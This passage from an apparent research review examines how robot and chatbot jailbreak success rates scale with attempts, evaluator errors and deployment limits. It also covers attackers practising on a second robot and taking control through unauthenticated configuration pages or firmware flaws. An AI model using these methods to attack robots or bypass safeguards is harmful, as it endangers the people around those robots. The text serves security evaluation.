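| 100 | 99% | 50% |

One attempt per goal is not enough to distinguish these robots. The attacker's success rate on the second robot will never exceed 50%, no matter how many attempts they make.

The direct prompts that Robey and colleagues tried on Dolphins, the self-driving model, come close to this second case. From their 14% success rate, the formula predicts that five tries would achieve 54% of the actions, but five tries achieved only one of the seven, which was ignoring a stop sign.

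Zhang and colleagues found an even larger gap when they tested two defences on the chat model Gemma-2-9B: a separate filter that screens each request, and SAGE, which instructs the model to assess the request before answering. The filter stopped 95.6% of individual attempts and SAGE stopped 99.8%, so attempts succeeded more than 20 times as often against the filter. With 100 attempts per goal, however, the attacker achieved 10 of 100 goals against the filter and 12 against SAGE. The formula, which assumes that successes are spread evenly over the goals, gives about 99 and 18. The filter's failures were concentrated on a few goals, and repeated successes on the same goal did not raise the total.

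### Eleven attacks with equal budgets

He et al. gave 11 chatbot attacks the same access to the target, with up to 100 calls per request. Some attacks use hand-written templates. Others, such as PAIR and TAP, use a second language model to search for a wording that works. Best-of-N randomly scrambles words, changes capitalisation and adds stray characters until a version works.

In a test of 200 harmful requests on Llama-3.1-8B, TAP succeeded more often than Best-of-N at a budget of 5 calls (60.5% against 43.5%), but less often at 100 calls (91.5% against 96.0%). The ranking therefore depends on the budget tested. The gap at 100 calls is nine of the 200 requests, and He and colleagues warn against ranking attacks on small differences at one budget. TAP also needed fewer calls on average, 16.2 against 27.4, so it could still be the better choice for an attacker who wants to attract little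 attention.

The reversal does not occur on every model. On GPT-4o, TAP was still ahead at 100 calls, by 85.0% to 54.5%. The next table gives averages over five chat models for a different set of 100 requests.

| Attack | ASR@1 | ASR@5 | ASR@10 | ASR@30 | ASR@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | 40.4% | 83.8% | 92.4% | 97.8% | 99.4% |
| TAP | 16.4% | 36.4% | 45.2% | 59.6% | 71.6% |
| Best-of-N | 9.2% | 27.2% | 38.4% | 59.6% | 78.6% |
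| PAIR | 0.8% | 29.8% | 36.8% | 43.0% | 54.4% |

ReNeLLM, which rewrites a request and hides it inside another task, had the highest success rate at every budget. PAIR, the attack that RoboPAIR extends, ranked last of eight methods at one call, third at five and sixth at 100. PAIR's attack success rate at ten calls (ASR@10) was about two thirds of its rate at 100 (ASR@100). If RoboPAIR's success rate rose similarly on a robot that was hard to jailbreak, a ten-round limit would miss a substantial share of the jailbreaks it could achieve with more rounds.

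More elaborate attacks did not always succeed more often. A single template from CodeAttack, which presents the request as a programming task, achieved 62% of goals on Llama-3.1-8B with one call. PAIR and Best-of-N achieved fewer goals even after ten calls.

These curves can also differ greatly on newer models. On GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, Best-of-N averaged only 7% success within 20 calls. ReCode, a new attack that He and colleagues assembled from the more efficient parts of existing ones, rose from 19% at one call to 70% at 20. They used a different evaluator for these models, so the figures are not exactly comparable with those in the table. Even so, a model with a low ASR@20 for Best-of-N can fail within 20 attempts of another kind.

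### Target calls or computation

He and colleagues chose target calls as the budget partly because every black-box attack has to query the target, while only some use a second model, a judge or gradients. Providers also limit how often users can query a model and may suspend accounts that keep sending harmful requests. Outsiders can count calls exactly, but they can only estimate how much computation a closed model performs.

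The argument about limited access is even stronger for a robot that accepts only voice commands, because Huang and colleagues point out that attacks needing many queries are slow and costly on such a robot.

Other researchers prefer to add up the computation used by the target, the attacker's model and the judge, including any gradient calculations, because an attack can make fewer target calls by using more computation elsewhere. On Llama-3.1-8B, ReNeLLM reached a 60% success rate with one target call per request, but it also made about 17 calls to the attacker's model. PAIR needed 13 target calls and only about 7 attacker calls for the same rate. For a 90% rate, ReNeLLM needed 4 target calls and 30 attacker calls, compared with 82 and 20 for another method, Rainbow Teaming. These figures omit ReNeLLM's calls to a filter that checks its rewritten prompts, so its total number of calls is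 higher.

An attacker who searches on a private copy of the model is more realistically limited by computation than by queries to the target. Ranking such an attack by target queries alone would make it look effortless.

A single total for an attack's computation doesn't show how often the attack queries the target, which can differ greatly between two attacks with equal totals. If a tester reports both figures, a reader can use whichever limit applies to the attacker in question.

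He and colleagues acknowledge that counting target calls leaves out prompt length, the price of using the models and the human work of writing templates. Their protocol also does not yet cover multi-turn attacks, such as the in-context jailbreak.

### Predicting success at larger budgets

Directly measuring ASR@1000 for 159 goals can take 159,000 attempts. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, estimate it from far fewer. (They call their method SABER, but it has nothing to do with Wu and colleagues' attack on VLAs.)

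They start from the repeated-attempt formula but let every goal have its own p. They assume that these values follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two parameters. Averaging the chance of N failures over this distribution gives the share of goals that remain unachieved. For large N, that share is approximately a constant times N^(−a), where a is the first of the two parameters. Dividing the share at N by the share at a smaller budget n cancels the constant and gives

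ASR@N = 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^a.

Suppose a tester measures an ASR@10 of 40% and estimates a = 0.4. At 100 attempts, n/N is 0.1, and 0.1^0.4 is about 0.40. The share of goals not achieved therefore falls from 60% to about 24%, so ASR@100 is about 76%. Another tenfold increase in attempts gives an ASR@1000 of about 90%. If every goal had the same p instead, an ASR@10 of 40% would imply an ASR@100 of more than 99%.

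When a is small, many goals have a very low chance of success, so the curve rises slowly. One sentence in the paper states this relationship backwards, but the formula is clear. In the example, ASR@1000 would be 85% with a = 0.3 and 94% with a = 0.5. Reaching 95% with a = 0.4 would take about 5,000 attempts per goal.

Feng and colleagues estimate a by counting the successes on each goal and finding the Beta distribution that best fits the counts. They tested the method on all 12 combinations of three attacks, two chat models and two evaluators. With 100 attempts on each of the 159 goals, their predictions of ASR@1000 were wrong by 1.66 percentage points on average, and by 6.05 in the worst case.

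A simpler method, which puts each goal's observed success rate into the repeated-attempt formula, was wrong by 12.04 points on average. It fails on the hardest goals. If a goal has a true success rate of 1 in 500, an attacker will probably see no success in 100 attempts, and the method then predicts that the attacker will never succeed. But at least one of 1,000 attempts would succeed about 86% of the time.

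Using the formula on a robot would be difficult. At half a minute per spoken attempt, 100 attempts at each of 20 goals would take almost 17 hours. Fewer attempts may be enough, since ten per goal predicted ASR@50 to within two points in two of the chatbot combinations. But the average error rose from 1.7 to 2.9 points when Feng and colleagues reduced the list from 159 goals to 40, and many robot tests use fewer than 40.

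A robot may also be unable to do some of the things the attacker wants. A robot with no arm, for example, can never grasp something and knock it off a shelf, however many times someone asks. But a Beta distribution gives every goal a nonzero chance of success, so the formula always approaches 100% as the budget grows. A tester would have to remove the impossible goals before fitting the curve and state how many there were.

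### The dispute over the power law

*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) argues that no single value of the exponent a fits the whole curve. In Biroli's measurements, the exponent rose from about 0.1 at two attempts to more than 2 at a few hundred. With an exponent of 0.1, making ten times as many attempts leaves 79% of the remaining goals unachieved, compared with 1% for an exponent of 2.

His alternative model assumes that the logarithms of the goals' success rates roughly follow a bell curve. This gives fewer extremely resistant goals than a Beta distribution, so attacks succeed on the last goals sooner. If he is right, Feng and colleagues' formula should tend to underestimate success at large budgets. Their results fit this, since the prediction was too low in nine of the 12 combinations and too high in only two.

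Biroli fitted both models to results from up to 100 attempts and predicted the share of goals that would remain unachieved after up to 10,000. On two Qwen models, his predictions were typically wrong by a factor of about 1.2, compared with 1.7 and 1.9 for the Beta model. Errors of this size can make little difference to the attack success rate (ASR). If 1% of goals remain, a prediction of 2% puts ASR at 98% instead of 99%. On the smaller Qwen model, the two methods were equally accurate up to about 300 attempts, and by the time their accuracy differed, fewer than one goal in 1,000 remained.

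The choice of formula would matter more for a model that still resisted most goals after 100 attempts, because the two curves could then diverge more. Biroli's evidence comes from open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and most of his experiments added random noise to the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model. He found the same structure when he changed the prompt's characters, which an outsider could do. Neither formula covers searches such as PAIR, in which each attempt depends on earlier answers.

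Biroli also shows that a short list of goals can distort the end of a curve. Once only the hardest goal is left, its success rate determines the rest of the curve. He argues that this explains a sudden acceleration that other researchers had attributed to the models. With seven goals, as in the RoboPAIR tests, a single difficult action could dominate the curve almost from the start.

### When a repeat is a new attempt

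All these calculations assume that each attempt gives the attacker a new chance. Zhang and colleagues found that one of their own experiments violated this assumption. They had sent the same prompt 100 times to a model with its temperature, the setting that controls randomness, at zero. The answers differed only because of small irregularities in how the computer processed them. This was in effect one attempt repeated 100 times, so the team raised the temperature and reran the whole experiment.

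One recommended check is to divide the number of distinct responses for each goal by the number of attempts. After the correction, this ratio was typically between 0.97 and 1.00. A low ratio can signal a mistake but doesn't prove one, because a filter may answer every blocked request with the same message.

Whether repeating a wording helps the attacker also depends on the defence. The next table shows how many of 100 goals an attacker achieved on Llama-3.1-8B with 100 attempts at each goal.

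| Attack | No defence | SAGE | Separate filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request, same wording each time | 52 | 7 | 5 |
| Request disguised as code, same wording each time | 95 | 67 | 13 |
| Request disguised as code, new wording each time | 99 | 74 | 57 |

The separate filter always gives the same verdict on the same text, so repeating a blocked sentence 100 times tests it only once. Changing the wording raised the total from 13 goals to 57. With SAGE, the model makes its safety judgement and writes its answer in one pass, so each repeat can produce a different judgement. With new wordings, the total rose only from 67 to 74, which could be chance.

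To test this explanation, the team ran another round with the temperature set to zero. The number of goals achieved fell from 59 to 16 against SAGE, but only from 96 to 83 without a defence. Most of SAGE's failures therefore depended on the attacker getting a fresh judgement with each attempt.

When answers vary, repeating one wording at first helps about as much as trying a new one in Biroli's model, but the benefit starts to fall after roughly six to nine repeats on the Qwen models.

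Spoken attempts on a robot are harder to classify. The speech recogniser may transcribe the same sentence differently each time, and the camera never records exactly the same picture twice, so a repeat may reach the model as a new input. But if a text filter checks transcripts before they reach the model, it will block an identical transcript again. A tester who saves the transcripts and the resulting plans can count how many were distinct. If the robot keeps earlier refusals in memory, even varied attempts are not independent.

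### How evaluator errors accumulate

The evaluator is the person, program or model that decides whether an attempt succeeded. Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2-7B each of 50 harmful requests 100 times without changing the wording. The next table compares the results with those from their main benchmark, where the model answered each request once.

| Evaluator | One answer per request | 100 answers per request |
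|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 0% | 100% |
| Trained classifier | 0% | 80% |
| Qwen3 with written scoring criteria | 0% | 50% |

The first evaluator counts any answer without a listed refusal phrase as a success, even if the answer is nonsense. Its 100% therefore means only that every request received at least one such answer. One of the researchers read the answers and informally judged that about 42% of the requests had succeeded. Still, repeating a request seems to have been enough to get harmful answers to many requests that the model refused when asked once.

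False positives accumulate as real successes do, so the repeated-attempt formula applies to them too. If an evaluator wrongly accepts 1% of failed answers, and its mistakes are independent, an attack that never works would appear to achieve 63% of its goals in 100 attempts at each. An attack with a real 1% chance of success would produce the same curve, so readers cannot detect the error from the curve's shape.

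To keep false successes below 5% of goals at a budget of 100 queries, the evaluator can wrongly accept no more than about one failed answer in 2,000. An ordinary accuracy check can't establish an error rate that low. Even if the evaluator correctly judges all 100 failed answers in a test, the exact 95% confidence interval for its error rate extends to 3.6%.

Real evaluators can be much worse. Biroli had people review 500 answers without seeing the evaluators' verdicts. Only 14% of the answers that one evaluator had flagged as jailbreaks were harmful, compared with 79% for a stricter one. His extrapolations worked for both evaluators. A smooth, predictable curve can therefore consist mostly of false alarms, and its good fit doesn't show how much harm the model would do.

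ASR@B counts a goal as achieved if one answer succeeds, so a person doesn't need to check every answer. For 50 goals with 100 attempts each, they can start with the first answer the evaluator accepted for each goal instead of reading all 5,000. If that answer is a false positive, the attack has to continue with the rest of its budget, because stopping there could miss a later success.

Nguyen and colleagues also recommend giving the unmodified request as many attempts as the attack. If the attack gets 100 attempts and the unmodified request gets one, the comparison counts successes that came from repetition as effects of the attack's wording.

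### What is known about robots

He, Feng, Biroli, Zhang and their colleagues measured their curves only on chat models. Nobody appears to have published a comparable curve for robot jailbreaks.

*Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a single success rate for each attack on a simulated household robot with GPT-4o as its planner. The paper used 300 unsafe instructions and counted a success only if the simulated home ended up in the harmful state. RoboPAIR, with ten rounds, succeeded 49.66% of the time, and BadRobot's contextual jailbreak succeeded 55.29% of the time. These figures don't show whether RoboPAIR would have overtaken BadRobot with 20 rounds, or how much of RoboPAIR's success came in the first two.

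The closest result to a curve of attack success against query count for robots is in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, where the failure rate rose as the attacker used more queries to design a patch. But the failures occurred in ordinary simulated tasks, so they don't show how many times an attacker must ask a robot for a harmful action before it complies.

A robot's curve would also depend on the stage at which the tester measures success. Liu and colleagues define separate success rates for harmful plans and harmful final states. The difference can be large. When Wang and colleagues protected their simulated robot with RoboGuard, the filter did not intervene in 87% of the RoboPAIR runs, yet only 29% ended in the intended harm. A curve for completed actions can also measure the reliability of the robot's hardware rather than the strength of the jailbreak. If a robot always accepts a harmful command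 but its gripper works 60% of the time, the curve for plans starts at 100%, while the curve for completed actions rises from 60% after one attempt to 94% after three.

Accidental failures also add up over repeated runs. Without any attack, the robot in *Hidden in Plain Sight* failed between 11.6% and 46.3% of its runs, depending on the set of tasks. If those failures were independent and equally likely for every task in a set, about 85% of the tasks would fail at least once in ten runs. A tester who counted any failure in ten tries as a successful attack would therefore report a high success rate even if the attack had no effect.

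Measuring a curve from ASR@1 to ASR@10 on a real robot would not take long. Testing 20 goals with up to ten spoken queries each, at half a minute per query, would take at most 100 minutes, plus the time to reset the robot. However, with 20 goals, each success would move the curve by five percentage points.

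## Matching the tested budget to a deployed product

A success rate measured with 100 attempts applies to a robot on sale only if a real attacker could make 100 attempts on that robot, or make them somewhere else first. To decide whether a published rate applies to a particular product, a buyer or safety officer can work through five steps:

1. Identify the attacker's channel. Someone who can only speak to the robot can't use an attack that needs typed text, and someone on the same Wi-Fi network may not need to speak at all.
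2. Estimate the time per attempt, including the robot's reply, its movement and any reset.
3. List what would stop the attacker from trying again, such as account limits, abuse detection, a flat battery or people nearby.
4. Ask whether the attacker could practise elsewhere, on a copy of the language model or on another robot of the same type.
5. Check whether the model, system prompt and firmware are still the ones the researchers tested.

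The second and third steps give a realistic number of attempts on the robot itself, and the relevant success rate is the one published for that budget. If the attacker can practise elsewhere, that number no longer limits the search for a working jailbreak. If the software has changed since the test, the published rate may not apply at any budget.

### How long a spoken attempt takes

Published timings mostly measure how long the robot takes to respond. In *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?*, Bajrami, Elshamouty and Kraus (2026) tested a language-model controller for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, with typed commands and simulated sensor readings. The median time per command was about 4 to 6 seconds with cloud models. *A Framework for Low-Latency, LLM-driven Multimodal Interaction on the Pepper Robot* (2026) cites response times of 3.84 to 8.96 seconds for earlier systems that let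 people talk to robots such as Pepper. In *Interpretable Robot Control via Structured Behavior Trees and Large Language Models* (2025), interpreting a command and carrying it out took roughly 4 to 9 seconds, most of it spent on the language model.

The attacker's speech can take longer than the robot's reply. At 150 words a minute, the eight-word request in the in-context jailbreak on the Go2 takes about 3 seconds to say, and the 95-word RoboPAIR prompt takes 38. Adding 4 to 9 seconds for the response gives a total of 7 to 12 seconds for the short request and 42 to 47 for the long one. These totals exclude the time needed to return the robot to its starting position. The table therefore uses 30 seconds as its middle assumption.

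| Attempts | 10 seconds each | 30 seconds each | 60 seconds each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | under 2 minutes | 5 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 100 | 17 minutes | 50 minutes | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 1,000 | 2 hours 47 minutes | 8 hours 20 minutes | 16 hours 40 minutes |

A visitor to a lobby could plausibly make ten attempts but rarely 100, and 1,000 would take more than a full working day. ASR@10 therefore covers about the largest budget worth considering for a visitor, while ASR@1000 applies to someone who lives or works with the robot.

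Spoken attempts are likely to get faster. The Pepper framework replaces the usual chain of speech recognition, language model and speech synthesis with a single speech-to-speech model, because people find a conversation natural only if the reply comes within 1 to 2 seconds. If the robot replied after 1.5 seconds, an eight-word attempt would take less than 5 seconds, and 1,000 attempts would take about 80 minutes without resets. An owner who relies on the slowness of speech would need to repeat the estimate whenever the maker changes the voice system.

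### What stops an attacker from trying again

A deployed robot's conversation mode may allow unlimited jailbreak attempts. According to Unitree's voice instructions for the G1, a user who has woken the robot can take any number of turns, and the conversation ends only after 15 seconds of silence. The instructions also recommend standing directly in front of the robot, within a metre, so other people would easily notice a long series of attempts.

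Companies that supply voice models often limit the length of a session. Google limits audio-only sessions on its Live API to 15 minutes, enough for 30 attempts at 30 seconds each. Laurence C (2026), a developer on Microsoft's support forum, reports in *GPT Realtime maximum session length 30 minutes* a limit of 60 minutes with OpenAI and 30 minutes with Microsoft's Azure service, enough for 120 and 60 attempts. But the attacker can start a new session when one ends, which may even help by clearing earlier refusals from the robot's memory.

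An account limit is harder to avoid because it carries over from one session to the next. OpenAI measures use of ChatGPT's voice feature over a rolling 24 hours. The Go2's limit is financial. Weston Robot's *Go2 Robot Dog* (2024), a supplier's guide, states that each new robot comes with 120 yuan of credit for data transfer and GPT services, and can connect only through its own hotspot once that runs out. The Go2's voice commands need an internet connection, according to the *Unitree Go2 User Manual* from MYBOTSHOP, Unitree's German distributor, so an attacker who used up the credit would probably have to stop until someone added more. Without a price per request, nobody can convert 120 yuan into a number of attempts.

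Abuse detection could stop an attacker much earlier. The manual warns owners that language-model and login data go to Unitree, so the company may be able to notice a run of refused requests and suspend the account, but the warning does not establish that Unitree looks for such runs. A buyer would have to ask how many refusals lead to a suspension, and whether the suspension applies to the phone, the account or the robot.

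Batteries and resets also use up time. Weston Robot gives the Go2 Pro a battery life of one to two hours and its standard charger a charging time of two to four. With one battery that lasts two hours and takes two hours to charge, 1,000 half-minute attempts would take more than 16 hours instead of just over eight. (A robot that mostly stands and listens may last longer on a charge.)

A bystander can stop the Go2 without going through the language model, because its remote control has a button combination that stops all motion immediately. This protects people only if someone is holding the remote and recognises the danger in time, which is more likely on the tenth strange request than on the first.

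### Practising on another robot

Most of these limits protect one particular robot, and an attacker can often buy another. Unitree's product page for the Go2, *New Creature of Embodied AI*, gives a starting price of $1,600. Weston Robot's specifications list no voice function for the cheapest version, the Air, so a useful practice robot would probably cost more. At home, the attacker could spread 1,000 half-minute attempts, more than eight hours of testing, over a few evenings and then say only the most successful sentence to the victim's robot.

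Qu and colleagues took over a Unitree humanoid through prompt injection with a single spoken or typed sentence. To prepare, they inspected the hardware, extracted the firmware and decoded protected software.

Practising on the model alone may be cheaper still. OpenAI's *GPT-Live 1* lists voice sessions at $0.05 per minute, so 1,000 half-minute attempts would cost $25, plus charges for any model that handles reasoning and function calls. Such practice helps only if the victim's robot runs a similar model.

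An attacker who practices has to repeat the promising wordings. Suppose an attacker tries 1,000 wordings once each, and each has a 1% chance of working. About ten will succeed, but each of those still has only a 1% chance on the victim's robot. Trying each of the ten 20 more times would take another 100 minutes and would show that most of them had worked by chance. If one wording worked in 18 of its 20 repeats, the attacker would have good reason to expect it to work on the first attempt on another robot.

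The next table compares an attacker who must search on the victim's robot with one who has already practised on the same model of robot.

| Limit | Searching on the victim's robot | After practice on another unit |
|---|---|---|
| Time per attempt | Restricts the search | Affects only the final delivery |
| Account and session limits | Restrict the search | Apply to the attacker's own account during practice |
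| Abuse detection | May stop the search | May still detect the practice if it passes through the maker's servers |
| Battery and resets | Slow the search | Cost the attacker time at home |
| Bystanders | Can interrupt at any attempt | Can interrupt only the delivery |
| Access to the channel | Required | Still required at delivery |
| Matching software and settings | No matching needed | The two robots must behave alike |
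| People and objects nearby | Present during the search | May differ from those used in practice |

No amount of practice removes the limits in the last three rows. To use the Go2's voice mode as Robey's team did, the attacker would need a phone connected to the victim's robot, which owning a second Go2 does not provide. The two robots may also differ. Unitree notes that its GPT function varies by country or region, and units bought on the same day may soon run different software because owners decide whether to authorise updates. Finally, the robots' surroundings may differ, so a prompt that sends the practice robot into a chair could send the victim's robot harmlessly across an empty room.

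For a robot that anyone can buy, the relevant measure is how often a jailbreak prompt developed on one unit works the first time on another. The robot's maker could estimate this by letting testers practise freely on one unit and then giving them one attempt per goal on a second, with the settings a customer would use.

### Checking that the software is still the same

A language model can be retired while the robot that uses it is still on sale. OpenAI scheduled GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo to shut down on its API on October 23, 2026, according to *Deprecations*, its list of models due for retirement. The November version of the list no longer includes them among upcoming shutdowns, and OpenAI will retire the remaining versions of GPT-4o on January 14, 2027. The Go2 prompts came from searches on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the physical tests of BadRobot and POEX used GPT-4 Turbo, and the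 Jackal used GPT-4o. There will soon be no ordinary way to repeat those experiments exactly.

A model's retirement does not prove that a given robot has stopped using it. OpenAI may arrange for some developers to keep using a model after its shutdown date, and a robot's maker may get its models from another company. Usually only the maker can confirm which model the robot is running.

The same model with the same written rules can behave differently after a software change. Bajrami and colleagues gave language models five safety rules for a humanoid robot, such as moving at no more than 30% speed when a person is within a metre. They then ran scripted sessions of 100 commands, including some that told the robot to ignore the speed limit. One version of the controller sent the model the full conversation each time, while the other sent only the latest 20 messages with a summary of the rest,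 and reported sensor readings only when they changed.

With the shortened history, GPT-4o-mini's average number of full rule violations per session rose from 3.8 to 7.2, although its other mistakes became less common. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed at or near zero violations. These averages cover only five sessions per version and are not jailbreak rates. But a maker might well shorten the history to save money without expecting the change to affect safety, so an owner needs to know about changes to the controller as well as to the model.

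### Getting control without the conversation

A jailbreak rate applies to an attacker who goes through the robot's conversation or its sensors. *Network-Exposed Configuration Attacks on LLM-Controlled Social Robots* (Akingbola, Ibrahim and colleagues, November 2026) reports an easier way to attack the Reachy Mini Lite, a small social robot made by Pollen Robotics.

The team first tried to attack the robot through conversation. They wrote 11 prompt-injection attempts by hand, in five categories that included extracting the system prompt, bypassing safety constraints and using tools without authorisation, and sent them as text instead of speech. None succeeded by their standard, but in one case the model accepted a false claim of administrator authority and saved it to the robot's memory. The team counted this as a failed attack because no unauthorised behaviour followed in that session.

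They call the test a "scoped manual control" and warn that it doesn't show the model is generally robust, since 11 handwritten prompts are not an automated search. Eleven attempts are also too few to rule out an attack that sometimes works. If the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, the exact 95% confidence interval for the success rate after 0 successes in 11 runs from 0% to 28%. An attack with a 5% chance per attempt would fail all 11 times in 57% of such tests, but it would succeed at least once in 100 attempts more than 99% of the time.

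Treating the 11 attempts as alike is generous, because they had five different aims. At least one of the five categories had no more than two attempts. If an attack fails in two out of two attempts, the interval for its success rate still extends to 84%.

The robot's configuration page, by contrast, had no password. When the page was switched on, any device that could reach it over the local network could replace the system prompt in less than two seconds. The team tried once from the computer that ran the robot and once from another device on the same network, and both attempts worked. The source code shows that the software never checked who was making the change, so two successes are stronger evidence here than they would be for an attack that works by chance. The new prompt remained in place after a restart.

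The demonstration only made the robot answer in French or Spanish, and Akingbola and colleagues did not verify that an attacker could misuse its camera or movements. They tested one device running one software version, and some Wi-Fi networks would have blocked the attack by preventing connected devices from contacting each other. They also examined the source code of 11 other robot and AI-agent applications and found the same kind of missing check in ten. These applications were hobbyist and student projects, so the result does not show how common the problem is in commercial products.

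Flaws in the Unitree G1 gave an attacker much more control. Paganini's *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (2026) reports that the security researcher Olivier Laflamme spent about three months studying the robot and found a way to take it over completely from within Bluetooth range. *CVE-2026-76640* (2026), an entry in the vulnerability database of INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity agency, lists G1 EDU firmware up to version 1.5.2 as affected and confirms that the attacker needs neither pairing nor a password. The attack gave control of the computer that runs the robot's movement, cameras and speakers, and Laflamme warned that an attacker could disable the robot's collision detection.

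The attacker's access changed within weeks. Unitree closed one of the gaps in its cloud service in July 2026, before Laflamme published his findings in late August. On August 28, The Hacker News could not confirm that any firmware version fixed the robot itself (*Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE*, 2026). Unitree released version 1.5.5.0 on September 1, according to Modern Robotics' *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026). That version reportedly blocks the attack, though Laflamme has not checked. An accurate account of what a nearby stranger could do to a G1 therefore has to specify the date and firmware version.

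Such routes undermine a black-box assumption. Someone who controls the robot's computer may be able to read a system prompt or filter rules stored there and use that gray-box knowledge in the conversation, so an attack success rate measured without it could be too low. On the Reachy Mini, the attacker could write the system prompt, and the model would follow harmful instructions as if they came from its maker. An attacker who can command the motors directly does not need the language model.

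A low jailbreak rate does not account for other routes of attack. If an attacker can choose between routes, their chance of success is at least as high as on the best one. Suppose jailbreak prompts work on a robot in 1% of attempts, but its configuration page accepts changes from anyone on the network. A visitor with the Wi-Fi password would succeed almost every time, and better refusal training would not help. Fixing the page would close that route but leave the jailbreak rate at 1%. *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2026) argues more broadly that safety in one layer of a robot does not make the whole robot safe.

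Many known robot flaws can be exploited without a login. A group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference launched a public database of robot flaws in December 2026. Modern Robotics reports that attackers could exploit 167 of the 255 robot-specific entries over a network with no login and no action by the user, and that only 127 of the 255 had a confirmed fix. These figures count known flaws, not the number of vulnerable robots. Still, a buyer who has seen a low jailbreak rate has reason to also ask for a network security test.

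### Applying the 2024 result to a Go2 sold in late 2026

RoboPAIR's 100% success rate on the Unitree Go2 is probably the best-known jailbreak result for a commercial robot. The table compares the test conditions with those of a Go2 bought in late 2026.

| Condition | In the 2024 test | In late 2026 | Does it still hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel | Speech through a phone app connected to the robot | The manual describes the same route | Yes, for someone with a connected phone |
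| Version and country | A Go2 with voice mode | The Air has no voice mode, and the GPT function varies by country | Depends on the unit |
| Language model | Probably GPT-3.5 | Unitree does not name the version | Unknown, and probably not |
| System prompt and functions | The 2024 text, which the team extracted | Updates may have changed both | Unknown |
| Place to practise | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through OpenAI's API | Newer models or another Go2 | Only with a new search |
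| Attempts on the robot | One spoken prompt per trial | Under a minute per prompt | Yes |

The software is the main uncertainty. Unitree still advertises conversation and actions through a "GPT large model" on its app page, along with continuous updates. It also describes gesture recognition and adjustable character settings there, and lists separate tutorials for "Benben Dog" and "AI Mode", so the assistant may have changed considerably. Robey and colleagues shared their findings with Unitree before publishing them, so the company has had about two years to respond.

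The 100% rate therefore applies to the 2024 software. The rate for a new Go2 is unknown, and a buyer has no more reason to assume that Unitree fixed the problem than that the old prompts still work. Huang, Li and colleagues found a gap between English and Chinese prompts, which suggests that the robot's safeguards were still uneven in December 2025.

Attackers could also take over the Go2 without talking to it. IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* describes a Bluetooth flaw, disclosed in September 2025, that gave attackers full control of several Unitree models, including the Go2. Whatever the result of a new jailbreak test, the owner of a new unit would still need to confirm that its firmware contains a fix.

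A basic retest could repeat the in-context jailbreak, which needs no search and succeeded in 34 of 35 trials in 2024. Five trials of each of the seven actions would take 70 spoken requests, or 35 minutes at half a minute each, plus the time for resets. If the jailbreak failed in all 35 trials and the trials were independent, the upper limit of the exact 95% interval for the average success rate across those actions would be 10%. That limit would apply only to this attack on the firmware tested, and an attacker who had practised on another Go2 might still do better.

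## Reporting attacker effort

An attack success rate can't distinguish between two systems if attackers eventually jailbreak both. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has found universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of harmful request, in every system it has tested, so every system scores 100% by that measure. But in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, Davies reported that the time needed to find a jailbreak rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours for some models over six months. RoboPAIR's 100% success rate on three systems doesn't show whether some took longer to jailbreak than others.

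Many attacks also require effort that their success rates don't reflect. Mia and colleagues list the need for many queries or heavy computation, and reliance on information about the target, among the common limitations of chatbot jailbreaks. Testers can show this effort by publishing a short record of what the attack used.

### A record for robot jailbreak tests

The table fills in such a record for RoboPAIR on the Unitree Go2, using what Robey and colleagues reported in 2024. The maximum numbers of calls are calculated as if every trial used a separate search.

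| Field | Why a reader needs it | RoboPAIR on the Go2 |
|---|---|---|
| Access during the search | Shows who could repeat the preparation | System prompt and function list, extracted from the robot; full text answers from OpenAI's models |
| Access during delivery | Shows who could carry out the attack | Speech, through a phone app connected to the robot |
| Target version and test date | Shows whether the result still applies | Probably GPT-3.5; firmware and test dates not reported |
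| Queries to the stand-in | Measures work that the robot's maker can't see or limit | Not reported; at most 350 per GPT version |
| Queries to the robot | Measures exposure to bystanders and account limits | 35 spoken prompts per GPT version; requests for the system prompt not reported |
| Auxiliary calls | Reveals work shifted from the target to other models | Not reported; at most 1,050 per GPT version |
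| ASR at several budgets | Lets readers choose the budget that fits their attacker | Not reported; one rate, for up to ten rounds |
| Stopping rule | Shows whether the testers picked the best of several results | Stop when both scores reach 10, otherwise use the highest-scoring prompt |
| Human hours and skill | Separates a beginner's afternoon from a specialist's month | Not reported |
| Equipment and cost | Shows who could afford the attack | A borrowed Go2, an iPhone and OpenAI's API; cost not reported |
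| Work reused across goals | Shows what an attacker with only one goal would still have to do | System prompt, function list and the attacker model's general instructions served all seven actions |

Robey and colleagues describe the attacker's access well but give few measures of effort. That seems to be normal in robotics. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) surveys AI agents that write programs for robots and finds that reports rarely state cost, variation between runs or how often the evaluator was wrong.

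Most of the missing entries would have been easy to collect. RoboPAIR is a program, so it could have logged the time, goal, trial, round, model called and scores for each call. The log would then give the number of target queries and auxiliary calls. Measuring success after one and three rounds as well as ten would have taken up to 70 more spoken prompts for each GPT version. A long prompt takes 47 seconds or less, so this would have added under an hour of talking to the robot per version, plus resets.

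Human hours are harder to report because the total depends on when counting starts. Robey and colleagues had to invent RoboPAIR, adapt it to the Go2, run it and read out the results. A second attacker could skip the invention and, for another Go2 with the same software, most of the adaptation. A tester should therefore report separate hours for developing the method, adapting it to the target and carrying out the attack. The total should also include help from other people. In their acknowledgements, Robey and colleagues thank two people for helping them set up the Go2 and a third for lending it.

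Attacker hours mean little without a description of who worked them. "Two researchers who had published on jailbreaks" and "a student who had never tried a jailbreak" are more informative than "expert" and "novice", because teams will use those labels differently.

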